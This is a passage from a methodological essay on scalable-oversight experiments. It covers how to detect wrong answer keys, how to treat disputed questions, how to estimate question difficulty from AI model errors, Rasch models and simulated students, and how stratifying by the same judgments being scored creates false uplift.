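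Human review confirms that a model's objection is, on its own, weak evidence of a flawed question. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024) reports ten multiple-choice questions on which the model disagreed with the official answer key. When the researchers asked it to reconsider, it accepted the key on four. Three experts then reviewed the other six, unanimously supporting the key on three and disagreeing among themselves on the other three.

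A simpler check is to review every question that almost no model answers correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions, did this for questions that at most one model got right. Two had wrong answer keys, both in the same high-school exam. The others were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see. This check is practical for a small set, but it misses wrong keys that several models happen to match.

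### What to do with disputed questions

Dropping every question on which experts disagree helps protect the answer key, but it also removes many of the hardest sound questions. Suppose a set of 1,000 questions contains 600 sound questions that experts answer correctly 95% of the time, 300 sound ones that they answer correctly 70% of the time, and 100 flawed ones on which they match the key 30% of the time. If researchers keep only the questions on which two independent experts both match the key, they will keep, on average, about 542 of the 600 easier sound questions, 147 of the 300 harder ones, and 9 of the 100 flawed ones.

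| Kind of question | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, experts 95% accurate | 600 | 542 | 10% |
| Sound, experts 70% accurate | 300 | 147 | 51% |
| Flawed | 100 | 9 | 91% |

The filter protects the answer key well, cutting the share of flawed questions from 10% to about 1%. But 70% of the questions it removes are sound, and it removes half of those that experts find hardest. Scalable oversight is meant for questions near or beyond the limits of expert knowledge, so a protocol's success on the remaining questions is weaker evidence of how it performs on the cases that matter most.

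Adjudication keeps more of these questions. Additional experts examine each disputed question, hear from the writer and try to settle the answer. In the review of biology, chemistry and health questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the disputed share was 25% when one reviewer's dissent was enough to count a question as disputed. It fell to 18% under a process with several reviewers and replies from writers. At GPQA's rate of almost $100 an hour, it would cost about $20,000 to have two more experts each spend an hour per question on 100 disputed questions.

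Adjudicators should write down their own answer and reasoning before they see the key or any AI's answer. Otherwise they may be swayed by what they see, as the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers were. Written reasoning also exposes some false positives, where an expert chose the right option for the wrong reasons. It helps question writers too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions from a workshop, required contributors to write out full solutions, and in several cases this revealed a mistake that led them to correct the answer.

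Questions that remain unsettled can go into a "disputed" stratum. Zhai and colleagues did something similar with their 689 uncertain items, labeling each with the source of the uncertainty and the expertise needed to resolve it. Accuracy means little there, but overseers' confidence is still informative. If a debate leaves most overseers 95% sure of an answer on which well-informed experts are evenly split, the debate may be making them more confident than the evidence justifies.

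Another option is to keep every question but give less weight to those with doubtful keys, and expert votes can provide the weights. In the earlier example, 80% of questions are sound, and experts match the key on 80% of sound questions and 50% of flawed ones. A question is then 91% likely to be sound if both experts match the key, 72% likely if one does and 39% likely if neither does. These probabilities depend on assumed error rates, which researchers would need to estimate from an audit. The votes should come from experts, not from the overseers being scored.

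For two-option questions, a sensible weight is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the answer key is right. A question then counts fully if its key is certain and not at all if its key has only a 50% chance of being right. Suppose 80 questions have keys that are 98% likely to be right and 20 have keys that are 60% likely to be right. Weighting reduces the expected share of the score affected by wrong keys from 9.6% to 3.9%. The drawback is that the doubtful questions, which may include the hardest valid ones, have little influence on the result.

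Researchers can also correct the score of a whole stratum. Rearranging the earlier formula for two-option questions gives

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − w) / (1 − 2w).

If 14% of keys are wrong, a measured accuracy of 68% corresponds to a true accuracy of 75%, assuming that overseers are as accurate on wrongly keyed questions as on the rest. The correction increases sampling error by nearly 40% in this case, and it depends on a good estimate of w, the share of wrong keys.

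Auditing a random sample of the hard stratum would provide an estimate of the share of wrong answer keys. If experts examined 50 questions and found seven wrong keys, the estimate would be 14%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This is too imprecise to correct scores finely, but researchers would know not to read a score of 86% as a failure of oversight. For most experiments, the best use of a limited budget is probably to adjudicate disputed questions in the hard stratum first, since most of the wrong keys are there, and to report the unresolved ones separately.

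## Can errors and disagreement among AI models show which questions are hard for an overseer?

The AI answers that help researchers find flawed questions can also serve as a proxy for difficulty. If 20 models attempt every question in GPQA's main set, they produce as many answers as GPQA's non-experts would in more than 5,000 hours. Researchers can then score each question by error rate, the share of models that miss the keyed answer, or by disagreement, how widely the models' answers spread across the options, whichever option is right.

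### Error rate and disagreement

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of models that choose each option, then

disagreement = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

Disagreement is the chance that two random draws from the pool of models give different answers. For a two-option question that a share p of models answer correctly, it equals 2p(1 − p). Disagreement is therefore 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 whether 90% or 10% of the models answer correctly. The table shows how the two scores compare when 20 models answer a four-option question.

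| How the 20 models answer | Error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 18 right, 2 on one wrong option | 10% | 0.18 |
| 10 right, 10 on one wrong option | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 on each option | 75% | 0.75 |
| 2 right, 18 on one wrong option | 90% | 0.18 |
| All 20 on one wrong option | 100% | 0 |

If difficulty is measured by disagreement among models, a question looks as easy as possible when every model gives the same wrong answer. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions that some models advise people to walk to a nearby carwash to get their car cleaned. If every model in a pool gave that advice, disagreement would be zero, even though an overseer would have an error to catch.

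High disagreement is more informative than low disagreement. The share of models that chose the most popular option can't exceed the square root of one minus the disagreement. If disagreement is 0.5, at most 71% of the models chose the same option, so at least 29% are wrong. If disagreement is zero, the models are either all correct or all wrong.

Unlike the error rate, disagreement doesn't require an answer key, so researchers can compute it for questions that nobody has answered yet, and a wrong key doesn't affect it. On two-option questions, it gives the same ranking of questions as the error rate if each question is answered correctly by most models. But researchers can check that condition only with a key, and if they have a trustworthy key, they may as well use the error rate.

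### Models that share mistakes

A large pool of models is less informative than it looks if the models tend to miss the same questions. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) compared models with 171 neuroscientists on 200 pairs of research abstracts. The task was to pick the genuine abstract in each pair over a version altered to give a different result. The study measured a pair's difficulty for people by the share who chose correctly, and for models by how much better the model predicted the text of the genuine abstract than the text of the altered one.

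The models' difficulty scores had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with each other, but only 0.09 with the experts'. Half of the models were trained on text with every character in reverse order, which no person could read fluently. Their scores correlated at 0.05 with the experts', compared with 0.13 for the models trained on normal text.

Noise in the experts' scores can't explain much of this gap. If those scores had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.09 to only 0.13. A bigger limitation is that the models were small, from the GPT-2 family, and trained only on neuroscience papers. Current models' errors may be more like people's. Epoch AI describes one school mathematics problem, something of a trick question, that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong and people get wrong too.

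Shared mistakes limit what a bigger pool can add. Suppose that, among questions that are equally hard for people, two models' errors still have a correlation of 0.3. Then n models are worth as much, as a guide to human difficulty, as

n / (1 + 0.3 × (n − 1))

models with unrelated errors. Twenty models are worth 3.0, and a thousand are worth 3.3. Adding models beyond the first few dozen makes the models' ranking more precise but brings it hardly any closer to the human one.

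### The Rasch model

Error rates are comparable across questions only if equally strong models attempted each of them. The Rasch model removes this restriction by estimating each answerer's ability together with each question's difficulty. The chance that answerer j gets question i right is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ)),

where θⱼ is the answerer's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. An answerer with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance on one with a difficulty of 1, and a 12% chance on one with a difficulty of 3.

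Suppose half of a group of strong models (ability 2) answer question A correctly, and half of a group of weak models (ability 0) answer question B correctly. The error rates are the same, but under the Rasch model, A has a difficulty of 2 and B has a difficulty of 0. A weak model would then have a 12% chance of answering A correctly and a 50% chance of answering B correctly.

If every AI model attempts every question, however, the Rasch model ranks the questions exactly as their error rates do, because a question's estimated difficulty depends only on how many AI models answered it correctly. The Rasch model still gives researchers a common scale for questions and answerers.

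The basic formula also has no floor for guessing. For questions with two options, adding a 50% floor would raise the 12% chance above to 56%.

A deeper limitation is that the Rasch model assumes questions have the same order of difficulty for every answerer. This may be roughly true within a group of similar models or a group of similar people. But applying a ranking from models to human overseers assumes that models and people share the same order, which is what needs testing.

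### A ranking from thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues ranked the questions by fitting the Rasch model to AI models' answers on six data sets of 756 to 12,032 questions each. The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with results for 4,354 to 5,870 models on each set. They sorted each set's questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest.

When they refitted the model with random samples of 25%, 50% or 75% of the AI models, the new rankings had correlations of 0.998 to 1.000 with the original. This is reassuring about sampling noise but little else. A quarter of the smallest pool is more than 1,000 models, enough to estimate any question's error rate with a standard error of under 2 percentage points. A random sample also contains roughly the same mix of model families as the full pool, so it would reproduce any mistakes those families share.

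The researchers also tested two models from the Qwen3 family, which had not been used to produce the ranking. Both models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. This is better evidence because it shows that the ranking applies to new models, at least on average. Still, the pool probably included an older generation of Qwen models, so the two new models were not fully independent of it.

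The ranking mostly had correlations below 0.3 with human-based measures such as school grade, expert ratings and question length. The main exceptions varied between datasets. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with the ranking on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Answer length had a correlation of 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The MATH questions all came from that set's hardest level, and this narrow range of difficulty probably weakened some correlations.

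Human labels can also combine kinds of difficulty that affect people and models differently. For *QuantumBench*, Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) had three researchers rate quantum science questions from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 could mean that the solution takes some thought to find, or that it is obvious but very tedious to carry out. A model that does long algebra quickly but misses conceptual points would solve the second kind much more easily, although both have the same label.

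One GPQA question has the difficulty label "post graduate" but is in the easiest tenth for models. It asks for a distinctive feature of a coating technique called High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, and the correct option is that the technique "generates short, intense plasma pulses". The word "impulse" in the question gives the answer away, so a layperson might well choose it too. The models' ranking is therefore probably a better guide than the label to how hard this question is for a human overseer.

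The other question is labeled "easy undergrad" but is in the hardest tenth for models. It lists four amino acids where a molecule binds to an enzyme and asks which mutation would most affect the binding. One option is a change at position 98. If that number refers to the DNA sequence, which has three letters per amino acid, the change falls in amino acid 33, next to one of the four. A biology student can work this out by hand, but a language model that skips the conversion will get the question wrong. A layperson wouldn't know how to approach it, so neither the label nor the models' errors directly measure how hard the question is for most overseers.

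Some of the disagreements may be due to flawed questions. A third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. "It moves faster in the same direction" is among the options, yet the question is in the hardest tenth, and two models with 70 billion or more parameters got it wrong. Either the models missed a question most children could answer, or the answer key or the scoring is wrong. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest groups and found no systematic mislabeling. In GSM8K, for example, they found five wrong labels, less than 4% of that group.

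### When a more complex model ranks questions worse

Kordi and colleagues also tried more complex versions of the Rasch model. The most complex had a guessing floor, a sharpness term and a ceiling on the chance of success, like the model Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys. It placed questions that no AI model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, in the fifth and sixth of the ten groups.

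A ceiling on the probability of a correct answer helps to detect flawed questions, but it can also put the hardest questions in the wrong stratum. This is probably because, when no model answers a question correctly, a ceiling of zero explains the result at any level of difficulty. The data then contain no information about the question's difficulty, so the estimate stays near the average where it started.

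Because of the guessing floor, the fitted model also sometimes treated correct answers to an easy question as lucky guesses and assigned the question a high difficulty. Allowing for guessing worked better in *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It used human results to rate the difficulty of mathematics contests, programming problems and chess puzzles, and leaderboard models' answers to rate three other sets. Where it used Rasch-type models, the plain version and the version with a guessing term worked best.

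Researchers who include a guessing term should therefore compare the resulting difficulty ranking with the raw error rates. If a question that nearly everyone answers correctly ends up in the hard stratum, the guessing term has made the ranking worse.

### Human difficulty or model difficulty

An older study reached a more favorable view of human measures, although its results are compatible with those of Kordi and colleagues. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, wanted to know whether models trained on easy questions would do well on hard ones. This matters for scalable oversight because people may be unable to label the hard ones correctly. They used seven measures of hardness across four data sets:

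- school grade or education level
- an expert's rating
- the type of thinking required, from remembering to evaluating
- the number of words in the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- how little probability smaller language models assigned to the correct answer

The measures correlated fairly weakly with each other, but the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, the study's main model, fell as questions got harder by every measure except answer length on MMLU. Hase and colleagues concluded that each measure captures a different aspect of hardness.

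A weak measure of difficulty can produce a clear difference between group averages. Suppose the share of models that answer a question correctly has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, and a human difficulty label has a correlation of 0.2 with that share. The 30% of questions labeled easiest will average about 12 points higher than the 30% labeled hardest. But the label explains only 4% of the variation between questions, so each group will contain many questions that belong in the other. A fall in accuracy from one stratum to the next therefore doesn't show that the individual questions were sorted well.

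The two research groups disagree about which kind of difficulty to study. Hase and colleagues define hard questions as those that people struggle to label correctly, because people's limits make oversight difficult. Kordi and colleagues object that human ratings are coarse and expensive to scale up. They also point out that models can struggle with tasks people find easy, such as counting. Since they study how models learn, they want a measure based on what models can do.

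The right measure of difficulty for an oversight experiment depends on the overseer. If the overseer is a person, the relevant difficulty is how often similar people answer incorrectly under the same conditions, and model errors are at best a substitute. If the overseer is a weak model, the errors of other weak models are direct evidence of difficulty, and grade levels and human accuracy are substitutes. The difficulty calculation should exclude the overseer's own score, for reasons the next section explains.

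The strength of the models in the pool also matters, because strong models make few errors. Suppose a weak overseer has an ability of 0 on the Rasch scale, and the questions range in difficulty from −2 to 1. The overseer's accuracy then ranges from 88% on the easiest question to 27% on the hardest. For models with an ability of 4, accuracy on the same questions would range only from 99.8% to 95%. Their errors would rank the questions in the same order, but researchers would need hundreds of answers per question to see it. A few dozen models about as strong as the overseer would be much more useful. Hase and colleagues similarly used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to identify questions that a weak supervisor would find hard.

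Measuring AI difficulty, by contrast, requires answers from the stronger system that the overseer is judging. An experiment with human overseers may therefore need answers from both that system and humans.

### Do model errors match real people's errors?

The comparisons with grade levels and expert ratings do not show how well model errors match actual human results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, using questions whose difficulty had been measured in large trials with students. They used 667 questions from the United States medical licensing exam, each answered by more than 300 medical students, as well as Cambridge tests of English reading and two parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. They gave the questions to 21 models and fitted the Rasch model to the results.

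The correlation between model difficulty and student difficulty was 0.13 for the medical exam, 0.31 for Cambridge reading, 0.30 for SAT reading and writing, and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. These figures are low even though the student data are good, so poor human labels can't fully explain the weak correlations that Kordi and colleagues found.

Many of the questions were too easy for the models. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students. In the easiest third, there was no question that most models got wrong. The mismatch therefore came almost entirely from questions that were hard for students but easy for models. This should reduce the correlation, because so many questions have nearly the same model score. A weaker pool of models might produce a higher correlation. But easy questions aren't the only problem, since SAT mathematics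 had a higher correlation than Cambridge reading even though it had more questions that nearly all models solved.

### Asking models to predict human difficulty

Researchers can also ask a model how hard people would find a question, rather than counting the model's errors. Li and colleagues did this with the same 21 models, giving them the correct answers. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with student difficulty. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. On the medical exam, the average was 0.13. The models tended to rate questions as easier than students found them, and their ratings agreed with each other more than with the students' results.

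Li and colleagues say that model errors match human difficulty even less well than model ratings do, which is true if the comparison is with the best raters. The average model's ratings correlated with human difficulty at 0.13, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41 on the four sets, almost the same as the whole pool's errors did. Both are weak measures, and the average model's ratings are hardly more useful than the professors' estimates described earlier.

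The ratings were also a poor guide to the models' own mistakes. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 reached 67%. When a weak model is the overseer, its own difficulty ratings are therefore an unreliable basis for forming strata.

Another approach is to have a model play students of different abilities and count how many answer correctly. Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, tried this on 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from a national assessment of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. For each question, they simulated a class of 300 students: 75 below the basic level, 105 at the basic level, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. Each prompt described a student's skills and asked the model to answer as that student.

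Averaging the results from ten models gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 with the real students' success rates, depending on the grade. Averaging three models from Google's Gemma family gave 0.75 to 0.82. The researchers picked those three because they had done best on these same questions, so the first range is a fairer estimate of the correlation on a new question set. When the models estimated success rates directly, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.14. GPT-4o's correlations were no higher than 0.15.

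The questions and the students' results are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Acquaye and colleagues argue that if the models had memorized the success rates, they would have done well when asked for them directly. This is good evidence that the models didn't memorize the success rates, but it is less convincing for memorized solutions, which could affect how often a simulated student gets a question right.

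The researchers also conclude that models with weaker mathematical ability make better simulated students. Gemma 2 9B, which solved 72% of the questions, had correlations of 0.61 to 0.74, while Qwen2.5 32B solved 93% and had correlations of 0.51 to 0.62. But Llama 3 8B solved 81% and had lower correlations than either, at 0.42 to 0.44, so the model family seems to matter at least as much as ability.

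Li and colleagues had less success with role-play. Telling a model to answer as a weak student usually changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point, so it still solved the questions that real students missed. Their prompts deliberately said little about what a weak student can do, while Acquaye and colleagues used the assessment's own descriptions of each level. That may explain part of the difference, although the models and subjects also differed. But role-play did improve ratings. Averaging a model's ratings across several student roles raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47.

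Even the successful simulations didn't show why students got questions wrong. The simulated students' most popular wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31% to 47% of the questions. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, not the 25% that Acquaye and colleagues give for four options, so the worst models did no better than chance. Oversight researchers who cut four options to two can't count on a simulation to pick the wrong answer that people find most tempting.

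### What a prediction is worth in validators

The correlations are easier to interpret as numbers of human validators. An estimate with a correlation of r with true accuracy explains a share r² of the variation between questions, while n validators explain n/(n + a + b) under the beta-binomial model. The estimate is therefore worth

(a + b) × r² / (1 − r²)

validators. The table applies this to the earlier example, in which true accuracies average 50% and a + b is 4.

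| Source of the estimate | Correlation with students' results | Worth in validators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of 21 models, medical exam | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Errors of 21 models, SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| Ratings from an average model, four sets | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| Ratings from GPT-4.1, four sets | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Simulated classes, average of ten models | 0.72 to 0.74 | 4 to 5 |
| Simulated classes, three best models | 0.75 to 0.82 | 5 to 8 |

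These figures are rough, since some of the correlations are for ranks and the question sets differ from the example, but they show that the choice of method matters a lot. Adding an average model's ratings to three validators' answers would raise the reliability only from 0.43 to 0.46, while adding a simulation with a correlation of 0.75 would raise it to 0.67, about the same as having eight validators.

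But the simulation succeeded on school mathematics, with students whose skill levels the assessment describes in detail. Nobody has described as well how a college-educated adult judges a debate about a story they haven't read. Researchers would have to test the method with real people on some of their own questions before they could count a simulated class as several validators.

### When models answer nearly everything correctly

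Error rates across models can't rank questions that every model answers correctly. Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May 2026, and the best models now miss very few questions in its Diamond subset. If ten models were each right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be right on about 60% of the questions, so about 119 of Diamond's 198 questions would be tied as the easiest. If the models shared mistakes, even more questions would be tied.

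Disagreement has the same problem, because it is also zero when all ten answers are correct. A proxy based on frontier models would therefore put most of Diamond in a single easy stratum, even though human overseers, and probably weak-model ones, would do badly on those questions without help.

When the overseer is a weak model, older and smaller models are a practical alternative because they still make enough mistakes to rank the questions. Kordi and colleagues ranked GPQA's extended set this way but left it out of their main results because it was too small for their training experiments. When the overseer is human, a ranking from weaker models would avoid the ties but would still need checking against human answers. On a set like Diamond, where few non-experts have attempted each question, even a modest number of new human judgments would probably add more information than results from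 another hundred models.

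## What goes wrong when difficulty is estimated from the judgments being scored?

It is circular to call a question hard because the overseers got it wrong and then report how well those same overseers did on the hard questions. An overseer's lucky and unlucky answers help decide a question's stratum and then count toward that stratum's score. The method is tempting because new human judgments are expensive and an oversight experiment already produces some.

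Suppose overseers can only guess on a set of two-option questions, so their true accuracy is 50% on every question. Three overseers answer each question, and the researchers call it hard if at most one of them is right. Out of eight questions, on average, one gets no correct answers, three get one correct answer, three get two, and one gets all three. The four hard questions then have 3 correct answers out of 12, or 25%, and the four easy ones have 9 out of 12, or 75%. Measured accuracy differs by 50 points between the two groups, although no question is harder than any other.

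Adding overseers shrinks this false gap slowly. With n overseers per question, the gap is about 80/√n points, so it is still about 8 points with a hundred overseers. With only one overseer per question, the hard stratum scores 0% and the easy stratum scores 100%.

Real questions do differ in difficulty. In the earlier example, where true accuracies follow a beta distribution with a = b = 2, three overseers would score 20% on the questions they made "hard" and 80% on the rest, a gap of 60 points. If new overseers answered the same questions in the same strata, they would score 37% and 63%, a gap of about 26 points. The ratio of the two gaps is 3/7, which is the reliability of a score from three people on this set. This follows from the formula for the shrunken estimate, which can also be written as

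expected accuracy = R × (raw share correct) + (1 − R) × (average of the set),

where R is the reliability. The second term is the same for every question, so any difference between two strata in raw scores shrinks by a factor of R when new people answer. This is true wherever the researchers put the cut-off.

| Overseers per question | False gap if all questions are equally hard | Gap for the same overseers, a = b = 2 | Gap for new overseers, a = b = 2 |
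|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 points | 60 points | 26 points |
| 5 | 38 points | 51 points | 29 points |
| 15 | 21 points | 42 points | 33 points |

Perfect sorting would give a gap of 37.5 points in this example. Scoring the same overseers whose judgments sorted the questions exaggerates the gap because their luck affects both the sorting and the scores, while scoring new overseers understates it because some questions are still in the wrong stratum.

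### False uplift

The error does more damage when researchers compare conditions. Suppose the unaided answers in the guessing example both define the strata and serve as the baseline. If the protocol is useless, aided overseers also guess and score 50% in both strata. The protocol then appears to raise accuracy by 25 points on hard questions, where the baseline is 25%, and lower it by 25 points on easy ones, where the baseline is 75%.

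With real differences in difficulty, the false uplift in a stratum is

(1 − R) × (average accuracy on the whole set − the stratum's baseline accuracy).

For three overseers and a = b = 2, this is 4/7 × (50 − 20), or about 17 points on hard questions, and −17 on easy ones. An error of this size can reverse a real result. If a protocol adds 10 points on easy questions and nothing on hard ones, the researchers will measure a loss of 7 points on the easy questions and a gain of 17 on the hard ones. The uplift over the whole set is still correct, at 5 points, so checking the pooled score won't reveal the problem.

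Estimating difficulty from the judgments being scored leads to regression to the mean. Questions land in the hard stratum partly because the unaided overseers were unlucky on them, and the next group of overseers has no reason to be unlucky on the same questions. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers find no overall change in neurons' activity after a manipulation, so they sort the neurons by their activity beforehand. The quiet neurons now seem to have become more active and the active ones quieter, but noise alone could produce this pattern.

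Neuroscientists call this kind of reuse "double dipping". A brain scan typically records activity at around 100,000 points, and researchers often pick out the points that respond most to a stimulus before measuring how strongly they respond. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) checked all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They don't conclude that the main claims of all these papers are wrong, since the distortion may be small or affect a minor result.

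To show how large the distortion can be, the researchers analyzed brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They used all the data to choose which points in the brain to examine, then tested whether activity there could be used to identify the type of object and the task. Accuracy exceeded 90% for both, but random numbers gave equivalent results. When they used separate data to choose the points, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. Circular analysis can therefore produce a false effect and exaggerate another in the same data set.

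Rigorous selection doesn't prevent the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region with a strict statistical test of A against D, then compared A with B in the same data. The difference between A and B was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with about 5 expected from a valid test. The first test had located the region correctly, but noise determined which points at its edge were included. Noise in the judgments likewise affects which side of a difficulty cut-off a nearby question falls on.

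### The same error in AI-assisted judgments

A study of AI assistance in medicine shows false uplift in real human judgments, although it sorts people rather than questions. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tested whether radiologists who made larger errors without AI gained more from it, using data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They defined the gain as unassisted error minus assisted error, so a radiologist who was unlucky on the unassisted readings would have both a larger unassisted error and a larger apparent gain.

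When Yu and colleagues calculated radiologists' unassisted error and their gain from assistance on the same patient cases, each extra point of error went with about 0.31 points of extra gain, a highly significant result. The relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two quantities. Weaker radiologists may still gain somewhat more, since a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a small effect. But the strong relationship in the first analysis came from using the same cases twice. Oversight researchers could make this mistake as easily when reporting that a protocol helps the weakest overseers most as when reporting that it helps most on hard questions.

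### Less obvious forms of reuse

Using the aided judgments to define the strata instead reverses the error. In the guessing example, the useless protocol would appear to lower scores by 25 points on hard questions and raise them by 25 on easy ones.

Combining the unaided and aided judgments cancels out the false uplift when the protocol is useless and both conditions have equal numbers of judgments, because luck in either condition then has the same influence on a question's stratum. The false uplift generally returns when the protocol works. Suppose three unaided overseers are each right half the time on every question, and three aided ones are each right 90% of the time, a true uplift of 40 points everywhere. If the researchers call a question hard when at most four of the six answers are correct, the measured uplift is 53 points on hard questions and 21 on easy ones. The unaided answers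 vary more than the aided ones, so they have more influence on a question's stratum. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly warn that selecting on the sum of two conditions doesn't guarantee a fair test of their difference.

Predicting difficulty from other features of the questions can also be circular. Researchers might use confidence, time spent, length and subject to predict how often unaided overseers are right, then form strata from the predictions. If they fit the prediction model to the same unaided judgments that serve as the baseline, it will partly fit the noise in those judgments. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this practice can produce substantial biases in field experiments that group people by their predicted outcome without the treatment. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the bias grows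 with the number of predictors and shrinks with the size of the control group, but can be substantial even with around 1,000 people.

Most oversight experiments are smaller than that. If an experiment has 200 equally hard questions, three unaided judgments on each, and 20 features unrelated to difficulty, the features will explain about 10% of the variation in the questions' scores by chance. Splitting the questions in half by the difficulty these features predict would then make a useless protocol appear to have an uplift of about 7 points on the "hard" half and minus 7 on the other. A reader could easily miss the problem because nobody sorted the questions directly by the judgments.

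### Selection in GPQA Diamond

GPQA's original validators can't provide an unbiased measure of human accuracy on its Diamond subset, because its questions were selected using their answers. This selection caps the non-experts' accuracy at one third. It also keeps the experts' accuracy at or above 50%, because at least one of the two experts answered each question correctly.

Even people with no knowledge would produce a large gap under these rules. If five people guess on every four-option question and two of them are labeled "experts", the "experts" will score at least 57% on the questions that pass the filter and the "non-experts" will score 17%. Both groups would score 25% without the filter. The non-experts score below chance because the rule removes the questions on which two or three of them guessed correctly.

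Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for how much a filter changes a score. Let A be 1 if the answer being scored is correct and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the question passes the filter and 0 otherwise. The score on the questions that pass then differs from the score on all questions by

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

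The covariance measures how strongly correct answers are associated with passing the filter. It is negative for the guessing non-experts, at −0.070, because each correct guess makes a question less likely to pass. Since 84% of questions pass their part of the rule, the difference is −0.070/0.84, or about −8 points, which lowers their score from 25% to 17%. A new group of guessers would score 25%, because their covariance is zero.

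Filtering questions on one measure can also distort a score based on another. Pan and Pan tested whether an AI model's written reasoning determines its answer by editing a step and checking whether the answer changed as it should. In their main run of 1,000 arithmetic tasks, the share of appropriate changes was 7.4 points higher on tasks the model had originally answered correctly than on all tasks. Differences in the number of editable operations accounted for 43% of this gap. Similarly, removing questions that non-experts answer correctly may make a set harder for experts, even though the filter ignores the experts' answers.

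The effect of selection on non-experts' accuracy on Diamond depends on how much the questions really differ in difficulty. With the earlier figures for a set with a mean accuracy of 34% and a standard deviation of 14 points, the original three non-experts would score 18% on the questions that pass, and new non-experts would score 30%. Luck would therefore account for 12 points of the original non-experts' 16-point drop. Researchers who compared them with new overseers using a useless protocol would find a false uplift of 12 points.

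The validators' accuracies on Diamond therefore can't serve as an unaided baseline. The rules favor questions on which the original experts were lucky as well as questions that are sound, so the experts' accuracy overstates how well a new expert would do. An AI model compared with these validators is measured against an expert score that is too high and a non-expert score that is too low. The gap between the two groups isn't evidence of how well the questions separate experts from laypeople, since the filter would create a gap even if the groups were identical. The experts' 65% accuracy on the extended set isn't affected because that set was unfiltered.

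The same caution applies to the other filtered sets. On QuALITY questions with five speed validators, those validators can't have scored above 40% if the question is labeled HARD, or below 60% if it is labeled EASY. The AI models that screened questions for Humanity's Last Exam score low on them partly because of the screening. Other models may score somewhat higher on the same questions.

### Difficulty defined by flip rate

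*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures how often AI judges change their minds. For each of 29 questions, two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two responses 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of those 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6%. To test whether ambiguous questions are the main cause of the inconsistency, the paper classifies a question as easy if its average flip rate across both judges is below 10% and as hard otherwise, then compares the flip rates of the two groups. The 14 easy questions average 2.9%, and the 15 hard ones average 23.6%.

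Luck explains little of this difference. Each question has 100 verdicts, so the flip rates are quite precise, and their spread suggests a reliability of roughly 0.93. Another 100 verdicts per question would probably show a gap of about 19 points instead of 21. With only three verdicts per question, luck alone could have produced a large gap. Even if every question had a true flip rate of 13.6%, about two thirds would show no flips and the rest would show 33%.

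More verdicts still wouldn't let the comparison answer the paper's question of whether ambiguity causes flips. Flip rates are higher on the hard questions because "hard" is defined as having a high flip rate. To find out, a researcher needs a measure of ambiguity that doesn't depend on flips, such as how often people disagree about which response is better.

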